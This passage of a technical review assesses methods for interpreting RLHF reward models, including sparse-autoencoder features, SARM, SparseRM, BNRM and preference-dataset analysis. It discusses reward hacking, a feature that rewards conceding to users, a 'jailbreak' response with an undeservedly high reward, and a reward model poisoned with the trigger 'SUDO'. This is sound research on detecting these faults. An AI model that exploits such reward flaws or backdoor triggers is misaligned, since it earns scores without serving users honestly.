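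The researchers picked the layers whose weights had changed most during fine-tuning. Since the learned features vary between training runs, they trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each layer and kept the features that appeared in both, judging by cosine similarity. GPT-4 then read samples of text marked with each feature's strength and described what the feature seemed to detect. To grade each description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the feature's strengths, then correlated the predictions with the real values.

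This grading can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still scores well.

GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in the model fine-tuned for positive sentiment as concerning opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the original model. That difference could easily arise by chance. Marks and colleagues also thought it implausible that so many features of the original model were about films. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for negative opinions from one for negative opinions of films. The researchers concluded that the results didn't show whether the model had properly learned its reward.

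Their longer follow-up, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), tried to measure this. It also studied tuned language models, with 70 million to 2 billion parameters. For the sentiment task, the researchers wrote sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful" to describe a film. They ran the activations through the autoencoders and measured how far the positive and negative versions were from the neutral one, giving the negative version's distance a minus sign. They then trained a linear probe to predict this signed distance for individual words.

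The probes therefore predicted how far a word moved the activations, and the researchers found that this was barely related to the reward the word had earned in training. On Pythia-160m, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.093. This is statistically significant, but the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. The correlations for the other two models were weaker and not significant. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words, but the signs used in training came from people's word ratings, so the probes, unlike the autoencoders, depended on attribute labels.

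On two other tasks, helpfulness and toxicity, simpler probes separated positive from negative texts with at least 99.8% accuracy. But a language model had rewritten the texts to be clearly harmless or clearly harmful, so a network that had never received feedback might separate them just as well.

Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge, from its own descriptions of the features, which ones were relevant to the training task. The features it chose were active on 14% to 20% of the inputs for which the probes predicted strongly positive feedback, compared with 4% to 9% for the average feature. When the researchers ablated the chosen features, the average reward of the models' completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. The chosen features therefore had some connection to the reward, but ablating them had little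 or no effect in two of the three models.

### Opening up a reward model

In 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied the method to an actual reward model. It was an open model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Brinkmann trained gated autoencoders on six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), each with about 32,000 features, using 125 million tokens of web text and preference data. Riggs then searched them for features that affected the reward:

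1. Score roughly 155,000 preference pairs and keep the 2,000 with the largest gaps between the chosen and rejected responses.
2. Estimate every feature's effect on the reward with attribution patching. To improve the estimate, average the gradient over four points between removing the feature and leaving it at full strength.
3. Shortlist the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and ablate them one at a time. This is about 100 times cheaper than ablating all 32,000.
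4. Read the examples on which a feature matters most, guess what it detects, and write new prompts to test the guess.

Training the autoencoders needed no labels. The search used preference pairs, and a person did the naming.

One feature in layer 12 responded strongly to "know" after "I don't". In one pair of responses, ablating it raised the reward of the response people had chosen from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the reward of the rejected response unchanged. Riggs then used the model to score answers to a question about the capital of France. "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the correct answer and an irrelevant joke.

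The other custom prompts worked similarly. The table shows how each kind of text affected the reward and how much of the effect remained after ablation.

| Text in the response | Effect on the reward | After ablating the related features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | Higher, but part of the gap remained |
| Repeating an earlier answer | Lower, most of all for exact repeats | Gap mostly closed with two features |
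| Web addresses | Invented addresses scored below an unrelated fact | Gap remained after removing five features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" added to a correct answer | Higher | Fell, but returned to the original level in only two of the altered versions |
| Conceding that the user is right | Much higher | Fell with three features, but not all the way |

The concession is probably the most worrying of these, because a policy trained on this reward could learn to give in to users whether or not they are right. The concession raised the score for questions about novels, mammals and planets as well as the one about Paris. Riggs also combined several of the phrases into a "jailbreak", his term for a response with an undeservedly high reward.

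The controls make it plausible that these features causally affect the reward. For repetition, Riggs averaged the effect of ablation over five questions and four phrasings. The effect was largest on exact repeats, small on paraphrases and absent on responses without repetition. Ablating the "thank you" features likewise did not change the scores of unrelated responses. These results are better evidence than a good description of a feature, because they show that removing the feature changes the score where expected and not on unrelated responses.

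Some of the preferences have an obvious source in the training data. One reader of the study counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the chosen one did. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. If the reward model could use only the phrase, the Bradley–Terry model would fit a reward gap equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, which is about 1.6 for web addresses and 0.3 for "I don't know". Ablating the "I don't know" feature changed the reward by 1.2 in the example above. The comparison is rough because that example was one of the most extreme, but the feature may represent unhelpful answers in general.

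The reward model gave "Thank you. No problem!" a high reward even though, as far as Riggs knew, the assistant in the training data never thanked itself and then replied. If so, the high reward was an extrapolation to text unlike anything people had judged, and counting phrases in the preference data could not have revealed it.

The study can't show how much of the reward such features explain in normal use. Selecting the 2,000 widest gaps favours features with large, blunt effects, and Riggs acknowledges that the search would have missed others. All the custom prompts were under 100 tokens and covered a single exchange. The search also found features that looked desirable, including ones for correct grammar and for staying on topic, but the write-up covers them in much less detail.

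### The limits, and tests on stronger models

Riggs and Brinkmann describe four main difficulties: one concept spread over several features, poor reconstruction in late layers, a weak reward model, and features that failed when tested. Later work has examined some of these problems in stronger models, but rarely with the same experiment.

Riggs thought the reward model was weak because it used an old language model and learned from inconsistent comparisons. Better reward models might not have such crude features. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, offer evidence that at least one kind persists. They had a language model write 500 responses in both Markdown and plain text, then looked for features that were reliably stronger in the Markdown versions. Ablating ten of these in each of six reward models built on Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on pairs where formatting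 favours the worse response. This confirms that superficial features exist in stronger models, but the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for, so it doesn't show that an open-ended search would find them.

**Late layers.** Brinkmann's autoencoder for layer 20, about 70% of the way through GPT-J, left much of the variance unexplained, and its features were harder to interpret. This may be because late activations in a reward model are not sparse sums of directions. That would be a problem for the formula above, which works best at the very end of the network. Sun and colleagues similarly found that reconstruction was good in layers 0 to 9 of a Llama-based reward model and then deteriorated sharply. Even in layers 0 to 9, replacing activations with their reconstructions changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, which could reverse the choice between two responses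 with similar rewards.

But Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model, whereas Brinkmann trained his on the reward model itself. Sun's autoencoders may have reconstructed the late layers badly only because reward training had changed those layers. Two studies that trained autoencoders on the reward model's own activations had more success. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) found safety-related features three quarters of the way through small Llama reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) detected misleading paraphrases using features from layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with slightly better results from the earlier layers. These results suggest that late features can be useful, though neither study shows that late reconstructions preserve the reward.

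Some features for famous names and film titles ranked high in Riggs's search, but he could not use them to write prompts that changed the reward. He suspected that they belonged to a broader group that responds to items in a list. Such failures raise the question of whether it matters which active features are removed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a good control for this, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had poisoned so that the word "SUDO" reversed its preferences. Suppressing 200 selected features restored the right choice in 95% of the reversed pairs, and suppressing 200 random ones restored it in 14%. For reversals caused by paraphrasing, both figures were about 35%. The choice of features therefore mattered a great deal for a fault with a single trigger but hardly at all for one spread over many small changes in wording.

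*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* tests a reward model with an autoencoder built in. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall benchmark score from 73.6 to 68.4. This suggests that the autoencoder's dictionary holds information that helps in judging responses, although the score doesn't show whether each entry means what its description suggests.

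Some concepts had several features. For URLs, the reward model had separate features for "https", the slashes, the dots and "com" or "org", and many of their directions were similar. Repetition had a main feature and a second one that responded to punctuation after the repeated text. The two had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, so a search for near-duplicates could easily have missed the second. Removing one feature may therefore make a concept look less important than it is, and so may ranking features by their individual reward alignment.

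Feature splitting may explain some of the gaps that remained after ablation, but so may the changes in wording used to test the features. Changing a response's wording usually changes several properties at once, and Riggs noticed that punctuation affected the scores for "I don't know". Part of an effect may also be in the reconstruction error. Removing ten or 200 features together, as the later studies do, can correct a fault without showing which explanation is right.

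Riggs and Brinkmann suggested training autoencoders to preserve differences in reward as well as activations. This should reduce the error that matters most, the error in reward, but make reconstruction somewhat less accurate overall. The dictionary's features would also depend on the reward model's output from the start, rather than on activations alone.

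## Can a reward model be built from readable latent factors?

Researchers can train a reward model whose score is an exact sum over latent factors, and it does about as well as an ordinary one on benchmarks. It is much less clear that people can understand the factors. A language model named most of them based on the texts where each factor was strongest, and the researchers did little to check whether the names were accurate.

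An autoencoder used to analyse a finished reward model fails to reconstruct part of the activation. There is no such remainder if the reward head takes only the factors as input. The three methods below all use preference labels, but at different points.

### SARM: a reward head on top of a dictionary

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes how to build SARM in two stages.

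1. Train a TopK autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. The autoencoder sees only the activation at the end of each sequence, because the developers wanted features for the meaning of whole passages, not single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.
2. Discard the decoder and every layer above the middle one. Attach a linear head to the feature strengths z_i, so that r = Σ w_i z_i, and train on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The encoder stays frozen, while the head and the layers below the encoder learn.

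The preference labels therefore train the head and the lower layers, but not the encoder. Training the lower layers changes the activations that the encoder receives. With the decoder removed, nothing keeps those activations similar to the ones the autoencoder learned to reconstruct, so a feature may come to respond to different texts than before. SARM names the features once this second stage is complete, so the names aren't outdated.

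Training the lower layers may also make the features more relevant to preferences, which the autoencoder's own training is not based on. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also objects that such features usually have the same weights for every prompt. SARM still has this limitation because it has no equivalent of ArmoRM's gate.

### Editing one weight

Because the reward is a sum, changing w_i affects only the responses on which feature i is active. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.0007, which is typical of the published examples, and a strength of 10 on some response. Tripling the weight raises that response's reward by 0.014.

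To test this on safety, SARM's developers found the feature most associated with the chosen responses in the safety part of RM-Bench, a preference benchmark. They multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Rewards rose for the good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else.

The rise in rewards follows arithmetically from the edit. The experiment also showed that a feature picked on one benchmark was active on safe responses in another, which is better evidence of its meaning than a list of examples. But "everything else" combined the bad responses to safety prompts with responses about mathematics, facts and other topics, so a rise among the bad safety responses could have gone unnoticed. The results are also distributions of rewards, which don't show whether the edited model became better at choosing between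 responses. And to find the feature, the developers needed examples that people had already sorted as safety-related, which amounts to using attribute labels on a small scale.

### SparseRM: choosing features by which response won

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published. Their method has five steps:

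1. Run the chosen and rejected responses through the network and record which features are active at the last token.
2. For each feature, subtract the share of rejected responses on which it is active from the share of chosen ones. A feature active on 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.4.
3. Keep the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.
4. Take the dot product of the activation with each of these 256 dictionary vectors.
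5. Feed the 256 numbers into a small network with 512 hidden units, and train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

The small network has 0.13 million trainable parameters. The reward models that Liu and colleagues compared it with had between 39 and 108 million, even though they were trained with a method that updates only a small part of each model.

SparseRM uses preference labels twice, first to select the features and then to train the head. PCA of response differences, by contrast, hardly uses the labels. If the labels were random, SparseRM would select features more or less at random.

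The labels also carry more information here than in ordinary preference data. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of three tasks: telling true answers from false ones (TruthfulQA), judging whether responses are safe (SafeRLHF), and judging responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming). When every pair in a dataset is about truth, the preference label is effectively a label for truth. The experiments therefore don't show that SparseRM could separate several qualities in mixed preference data.

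The next table shows accuracy for different inputs to the head, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

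Random directions achieve most of the performance, as they did for Decomposed Reward Models. The feature strengths, which are the easiest input to interpret, do no better overall than random directions. Projections do better but are harder to interpret, because dictionary vectors overlap, so a projection can reflect features that are switched off. The hidden units then mix all 256 numbers, so no feature has a single weight to inspect or edit. SparseRM is a compact reward model with a partly interpretable input, but its score is not a sum over readable factors.

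Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new kinds of text. They had language models write their own preference pairs, used a reward model to discard doubtful ones, and trained on the rest. Filtering with SparseRM gave 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% with the whole-activation version. With 1,000 test examples, this 1.2-point gap could be due to chance, and the gaps on the other tasks were smaller.

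### Factors that can only add to the reward

SARM and SparseRM both take their features from an autoencoder that learned nothing about reward. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn the factors and the reward together from preference labels. Their model, BNRM, computes

r = Σ θ_k Φ_k

over 1,024 factors. Here θ_k is the strength of factor k in a particular response, and Φ_k is its weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative.

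Both have a Gamma prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing any data. With the settings Duan and colleagues use, the prior density is e^(−x), so values near zero are the most likely. The negative logarithm of this density is x, so the prior acts much like the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder.

For each response, the network outputs a distribution over θ_k instead of a single number, to represent uncertainty about noisy preferences. Duan and colleagues use a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive values and is easy to sample:

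θ_k = λ_k (−log(1 − u))^(1/κ_k)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the network computes the scale λ_k and the shape κ_k. A ReLU can set λ_k to zero, which switches the factor off. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for departing from the priors, multiplied by 0.00001.

SARM can give offensive language a negative weight, but BNRM can't. In BNRM, a bad trait can lower the reward only by weakening other factors, so a list of its factors can't include one that the model penalises.

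### Does non-negativity settle which factors are right?

Non-negativity rules out some of the alternative descriptions that rotation allows. In the rotated version of the toy reward model, BNRM would not allow response A's reading of −0.4 on "long but unhelpful" or that direction's weight of −0.2.

But other descriptions still give the same reward. One replaces "helpful" with a mixed factor, equal to helpfulness plus a quarter of length, and halves the weight on length. Another puts the whole reward into a single factor with a weight of 1. The table shows each factor's contribution to the reward, excluding the constant.

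| Response | Helpful | Long | Mixed factor | Long, with half the weight | Single factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three descriptions use only non-negative strengths and weights, and they give identical rewards.

Duan and colleagues nevertheless claim a mathematical guarantee that the factors are unique up to order and scale. The claim draws on research into non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table of data into two non-negative tables. The review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that this factorisation can recover the true factors where methods such as singular value decomposition can't. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision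 Layer* (2025) applies the idea to the last layer of a classifier, but argues only for partial identifiability, meaning that some of the factors are unique.

The argument doesn't carry over to a reward model. One of its conditions is that some output depends only on the factor in question. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs that might meet this condition, but a reward model has just one, so the condition holds only if a single factor determines the entire reward, as in the "single factor" column. The prior may still make training favour one description over another, but the favoured description need not be the meaningful one.

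### Length bias and reward hacking

The practical results for BNRM are more encouraging than the theory. Duan and colleagues tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network and 0.123 for BNRM, although nobody had specified length as a problem to correct.

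Although BNRM's scores correlated less with length, both models still preferred the longer, worse response in most of these pairs. The ordinary model chose correctly only 33.6% of the time, and BNRM's reported gain over it was 2.7 points.

Reward hacking means that a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. To test for it, Duan and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the picks with a separate reward model built on Mistral-7B. With the newer of two Gemma networks, the ordinary model gave its picks the highest scores, but the Mistral model rated them lowest and BNRM's picks highest. This is good evidence that BNRM is harder to exploit, although the Mistral model was trained on the same preference data and might share some of the biases.

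The reinforcement learning results are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues trained two Llama-based policies with BNRM and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the other. But the starting models' eight listed scores actually average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two tests, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension. For the second policy, four of the five competing reward methods do better than BNRM when their averages are also recalculated.

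In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 rated the first policy's answers better than the starting model's in 50% of cases and worse in 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs also favoured the trained policy on average. These comparisons show that training with BNRM improved the answers, but an ordinary reward model might have improved them too.

It is also unclear which part of BNRM makes it more accurate. Making the penalty for departing from the priors ten times weaker barely changed accuracy on RewardBench (from 72.5% to 72.7%), so the sparse priors probably aren't the main cause. The ordinary model scored 64.5%, but Duan and colleagues trained it with one fifth of BNRM's learning rate. Non-negativity, the random sampling and the learning rate could each explain part of the difference.

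### What readability costs in accuracy

All three methods seem to lose little accuracy, though only SparseRM has a close comparison. Its head is at most 0.3 points less accurate than one that reads the whole activation. Duan and colleagues report that using BNRM to refine the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 93.1% to 93.6%.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 with about 4 billion parameters, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model nearly twice its size. Most of this advantage comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored 2.9 points lower on safety. Its developers describe its overall score as the highest of the models they compared, but they left out many stronger ones. Their model card, *SARM*, reports that it ranked 18th on the full leaderboard in December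 2025.

Other people trained the Skywork model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readable features. The missing comparison is with an ordinary head on the same half-depth network, trained on the same pairs. If that model scored 76, the readable features would be lowering SARM's score by more than two points.

The experiments in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* on a smaller Llama model also show that a benchmark score is little help in judging an explanation of the reward. The model scored 62.0 with 48 active features and 62.9 with 240. A reward made up of 48 contributions could suggest quite different reasons from one made up of 240, and benchmark accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

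### Names taken from top examples

To name each SARM feature, the developers gave GPT-4o texts from RM-Bench that activated it. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of the feature and rated how consistent the pattern was, from 1 to 5. The rating used the same texts as the explanation, so it couldn't show whether the explanation would hold for new texts.

Some of the published examples don't fit the names of their features. The feature for "ethical considerations" responds to a polite offer to answer further questions. One sentence about making a program easier to maintain appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". These features may be broader than their names suggest, or they may respond more to how helpful answers usually end. The developers acknowledge that training an autoencoder without labels doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

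SparseRM takes its feature names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature descriptions. Of the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA, four have descriptions related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "negation or disagreement". The match is plausible, but the descriptions predate SparseRM, and finding four that fit the task is a weak test.

The names for BNRM's factors are the least convincing. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-5 each factor's weight, its top examples, and whether each example was a chosen or rejected response. Factor 343 was strongest on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, and GPT-5 called it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". But this factor has one of the 20 highest weights, and factors in BNRM can only raise the reward, so either the name is wrong or the model rewards bad refusals. Elsewhere in the paper, the same factor appears in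 a group for safety refusals and polite alternative suggestions.

Duan and colleagues also trained BNRM with other random seeds, another network and another dataset, and report that seven groups of factors reappeared every time. Their table shows only four of the seven in every setting. It also puts some factors in more than one group. In one run, factor 823 represents both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them. It may detect dangerous topics regardless of how the model responds, but the top examples alone aren't enough to confirm that.

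*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) names concepts such as helpfulness and coherence in advance, so the names don't have to be guessed afterwards. It then collects judgements of which response in a pair is better on each concept. An algorithm selects the most informative comparisons so that fewer are needed, but these judgements are still attribute labels.

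## How much of what is found comes from the response pairs?

A method can find only differences that are present in its response pairs, and preference labels show which of those differences predict people's choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 160 ways paired responses differed across seven preference datasets, of which only 98 predicted people's choices. Many of the directions found from such pairs may therefore reflect how the responses were generated. Even a difference that predicts people's choices may not affect a particular reward model's scores.

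### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the measurable and expressed preferences in a preference dataset. A measurable preference is a property that varies between the two responses in a pair, so labels could show whether people like it. An expressed preference is a property that predicts which response wins. For example, if both responses to every question are secular, the dataset can't show whether anyone would prefer a religious answer, however many people label it.

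Their method finds the measurable preferences first and uses the labels only at the end.

1. Turn each response into a text embedding of 1,536 numbers, subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The dictionary has 32 features, of which about four are active on each pair. Feature strengths can be negative here: a positive strength means that A shows more of the property, and a negative one that B does.
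2. Show GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and uses the description to judge which response shows more of the property. Keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with its strengths.
3. For each remaining feature, fit a logistic regression on the preference labels:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

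Here z_j is the strength of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β_j measures how well the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant.

The first step needs only pairs of responses, the second adds a language model's descriptions, and the third adds preference labels. PCA of response differences also barely uses the labels, so it too finds mainly measurable preferences.

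Unlike this regression, the training of an ordinary reward model doesn't control for length, so the two may weight the same features differently.

The counts of 160 and 98 also depend on the size of the dataset. In Community Alignment, the largest dataset, 29 of 31 features predicted the choice, compared with 7 of 22 in LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Some of the 62 features that did not predict the choice may have effects too small to detect.

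### How good are the features?

A description can be kept even if it correlates only weakly with the feature's strength. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in strength. The average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as starting points and reading examples across a range of feature strengths.

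The autoencoder did much better than PCA on this test: an average of 19.6 of its features passed, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components of the embedding differences. Even the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance did better than PCA, with 12.7 passing. Part of the gap may come from the test, which uses only pairs on which a feature is active. For the autoencoder, these are pairs with a clear difference, but a principal component is almost never exactly zero, so its test includes pairs that barely differ on it. Still, PCA's low score is a reason to doubt that the components in Decomposed Reward Models have simple names, although those components came from a network's activations and not from text embeddings.

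Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's choices the features explain by predicting the labels from the features together. The table gives the AUC for the five datasets they plot, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The last column gives the features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's.

| Dataset | Trained reward model | Text embeddings | 32 features | Share of reward model's gain |
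|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, the features keep 84% of the gain available from the embeddings, though only about four are active per pair. But on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the features miss a great deal that affects the reward model's scores, and most of it is missing from the embeddings too. Letting the embeddings of the prompt and response interact raised their AUC only to 0.674. Text embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding, from all seven datasets. A list of features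 from embeddings can therefore leave out some of the main reasons for a reward model's score.

Community Alignment includes annotators' written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the judge did not consider direction, so "does not discuss AI" counted as a match for an annotator who liked the discussion of AI. Annotators also tend to mention what is in the response they chose, so a feature could match without being the reason for the choice.

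Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They judged whether each description was clear and worth exploring, not whether it fitted the feature.

### Changing only the responses

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the features from the two datasets look quite different. In PRISM, responses differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were produced. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for several responses with "diverse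 values".

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, tested the effect of the responses directly, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences along both dimensions varied widely within each country, while language models varied much less. With ordinary sampling, a set of four English responses to an everyday question included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

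The researchers then built preference datasets that used the same prompts but different responses. In each dataset, a GPT-4o judge always chose the response closer to one value. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on these datasets and compared them with the original model on how well they expressed that value. The fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time when the responses were deliberately varied, but only about as often as chance when the responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 models.

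The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so errors in how it judged traditional values, for example, could affect both. But because it did both for every dataset, the responses are the likely cause of the improvement. The experiment trained chat models, not reward models, though a reward model trained on the same pairs would also have too few informative comparisons.

Deliberately varying the responses can also cause problems. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant. In one, a user asks for help building a website, and a response opens with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to the environment probably wasn't the reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist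 or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

Drawing responses from too few sources carries a related risk, because if one model writes all the better responses, its habits will show up as differences within the pairs and seem to be preferences too. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs built from two generating models with pairs drawn from a larger pool and ranked by a judge. With the prompts and the difference in quality held fixed, they led to quite different training dynamics, which the paper attributes to quirks of the two generators. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

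### Opposite preferences, and a relabelling experiment

People generally choose direct answers and structured formatting across datasets, but many other expressed preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having a language model judge which response showed more of a given property in 10,000 pairs from each.

Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users liked an informal tone, which PRISM annotators disliked more than any other property compared. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment. Mixing datasets with conflicting preferences like these is common, and it could cancel a preference out or teach the reward model something neither group wanted.

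These reversals could come from differences in the response pairs rather than in people's values. People judge a joke on Reddit against other users' comments, but a joke in HH-RLHF against an assistant's advice. Each figure also averages over people. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose.

The most serious conflict concerns harmful requests. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests, but on LMArena the strongest effect was a 31-point penalty for refusing. The researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were appropriate and the winning responses were often unsafe.

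They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the feature and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose 37 points, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The same relabelling moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in a ranking based on LMArena votes.

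Changing the labels on the pairs that one feature picked out changed the reward model's behaviour in the expected way. This is the best evidence that features found in text embeddings can matter to a reward model, but the new model still got most of the safety comparisons wrong. The judgement that the original votes were mistakes also came from the researchers rather than the method. It is human input about a named quality, even though they didn't label each pair by hand.

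### What the pairs cannot teach

A direction that never varies between the two responses in a pair, such as the prompt's topic, cancels out in their difference. No method can therefore find it in the differences, and a reward head can't learn from the labels how to weight it.

Rare variation leaves the weight uncertain. Suppose a property differs by one unit in n pairs, independently of everything else, and the choices are close to even. The standard error of its weight is then about 2/√n. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this gives:

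| Pairs in which the property differs | Standard error of its weight |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.63 |

With only ten informative pairs, the error is larger than the weight of 0.5 on length in the toy reward model. An ordinary test set would also contain few such pairs, so the error would barely lower accuracy. It becomes a problem if a policy starts writing responses that vary along this direction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the usual way of fitting a linear reward converges to the true one, but that training a policy on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic version, which allows for uncertainty in the reward, does better if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

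The same cancellation occurs in DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how each pair would change a language model's parameters. More than 90% of the changes were close to zero, compared with 4–20% in ordinary fine-tuning on single responses. According to the paper, this is because paired responses share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the contributions of those tokens cancel.

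A reward model's score can still depend on features that its pairs leave out. Full training also changes the layers below the head, which can alter the score along directions that no pair tested. The network also had tendencies before it was trained on any pairs. Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on the same roughly 77,000 pairs and tracked how they ranked words about individual achievement and words about relationships. The gap between the two models narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further runs, the two models became close after roughly 100,000 pairs, but a model built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both at that point.

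It isn't clear whether the gap persisted because the pairs seldom differed in these values or because the starting tendencies were strong. Either way, analysing only the preference data could miss such a direction, so one would have to look at the reward model's activations.

### Connecting the text to the reward model

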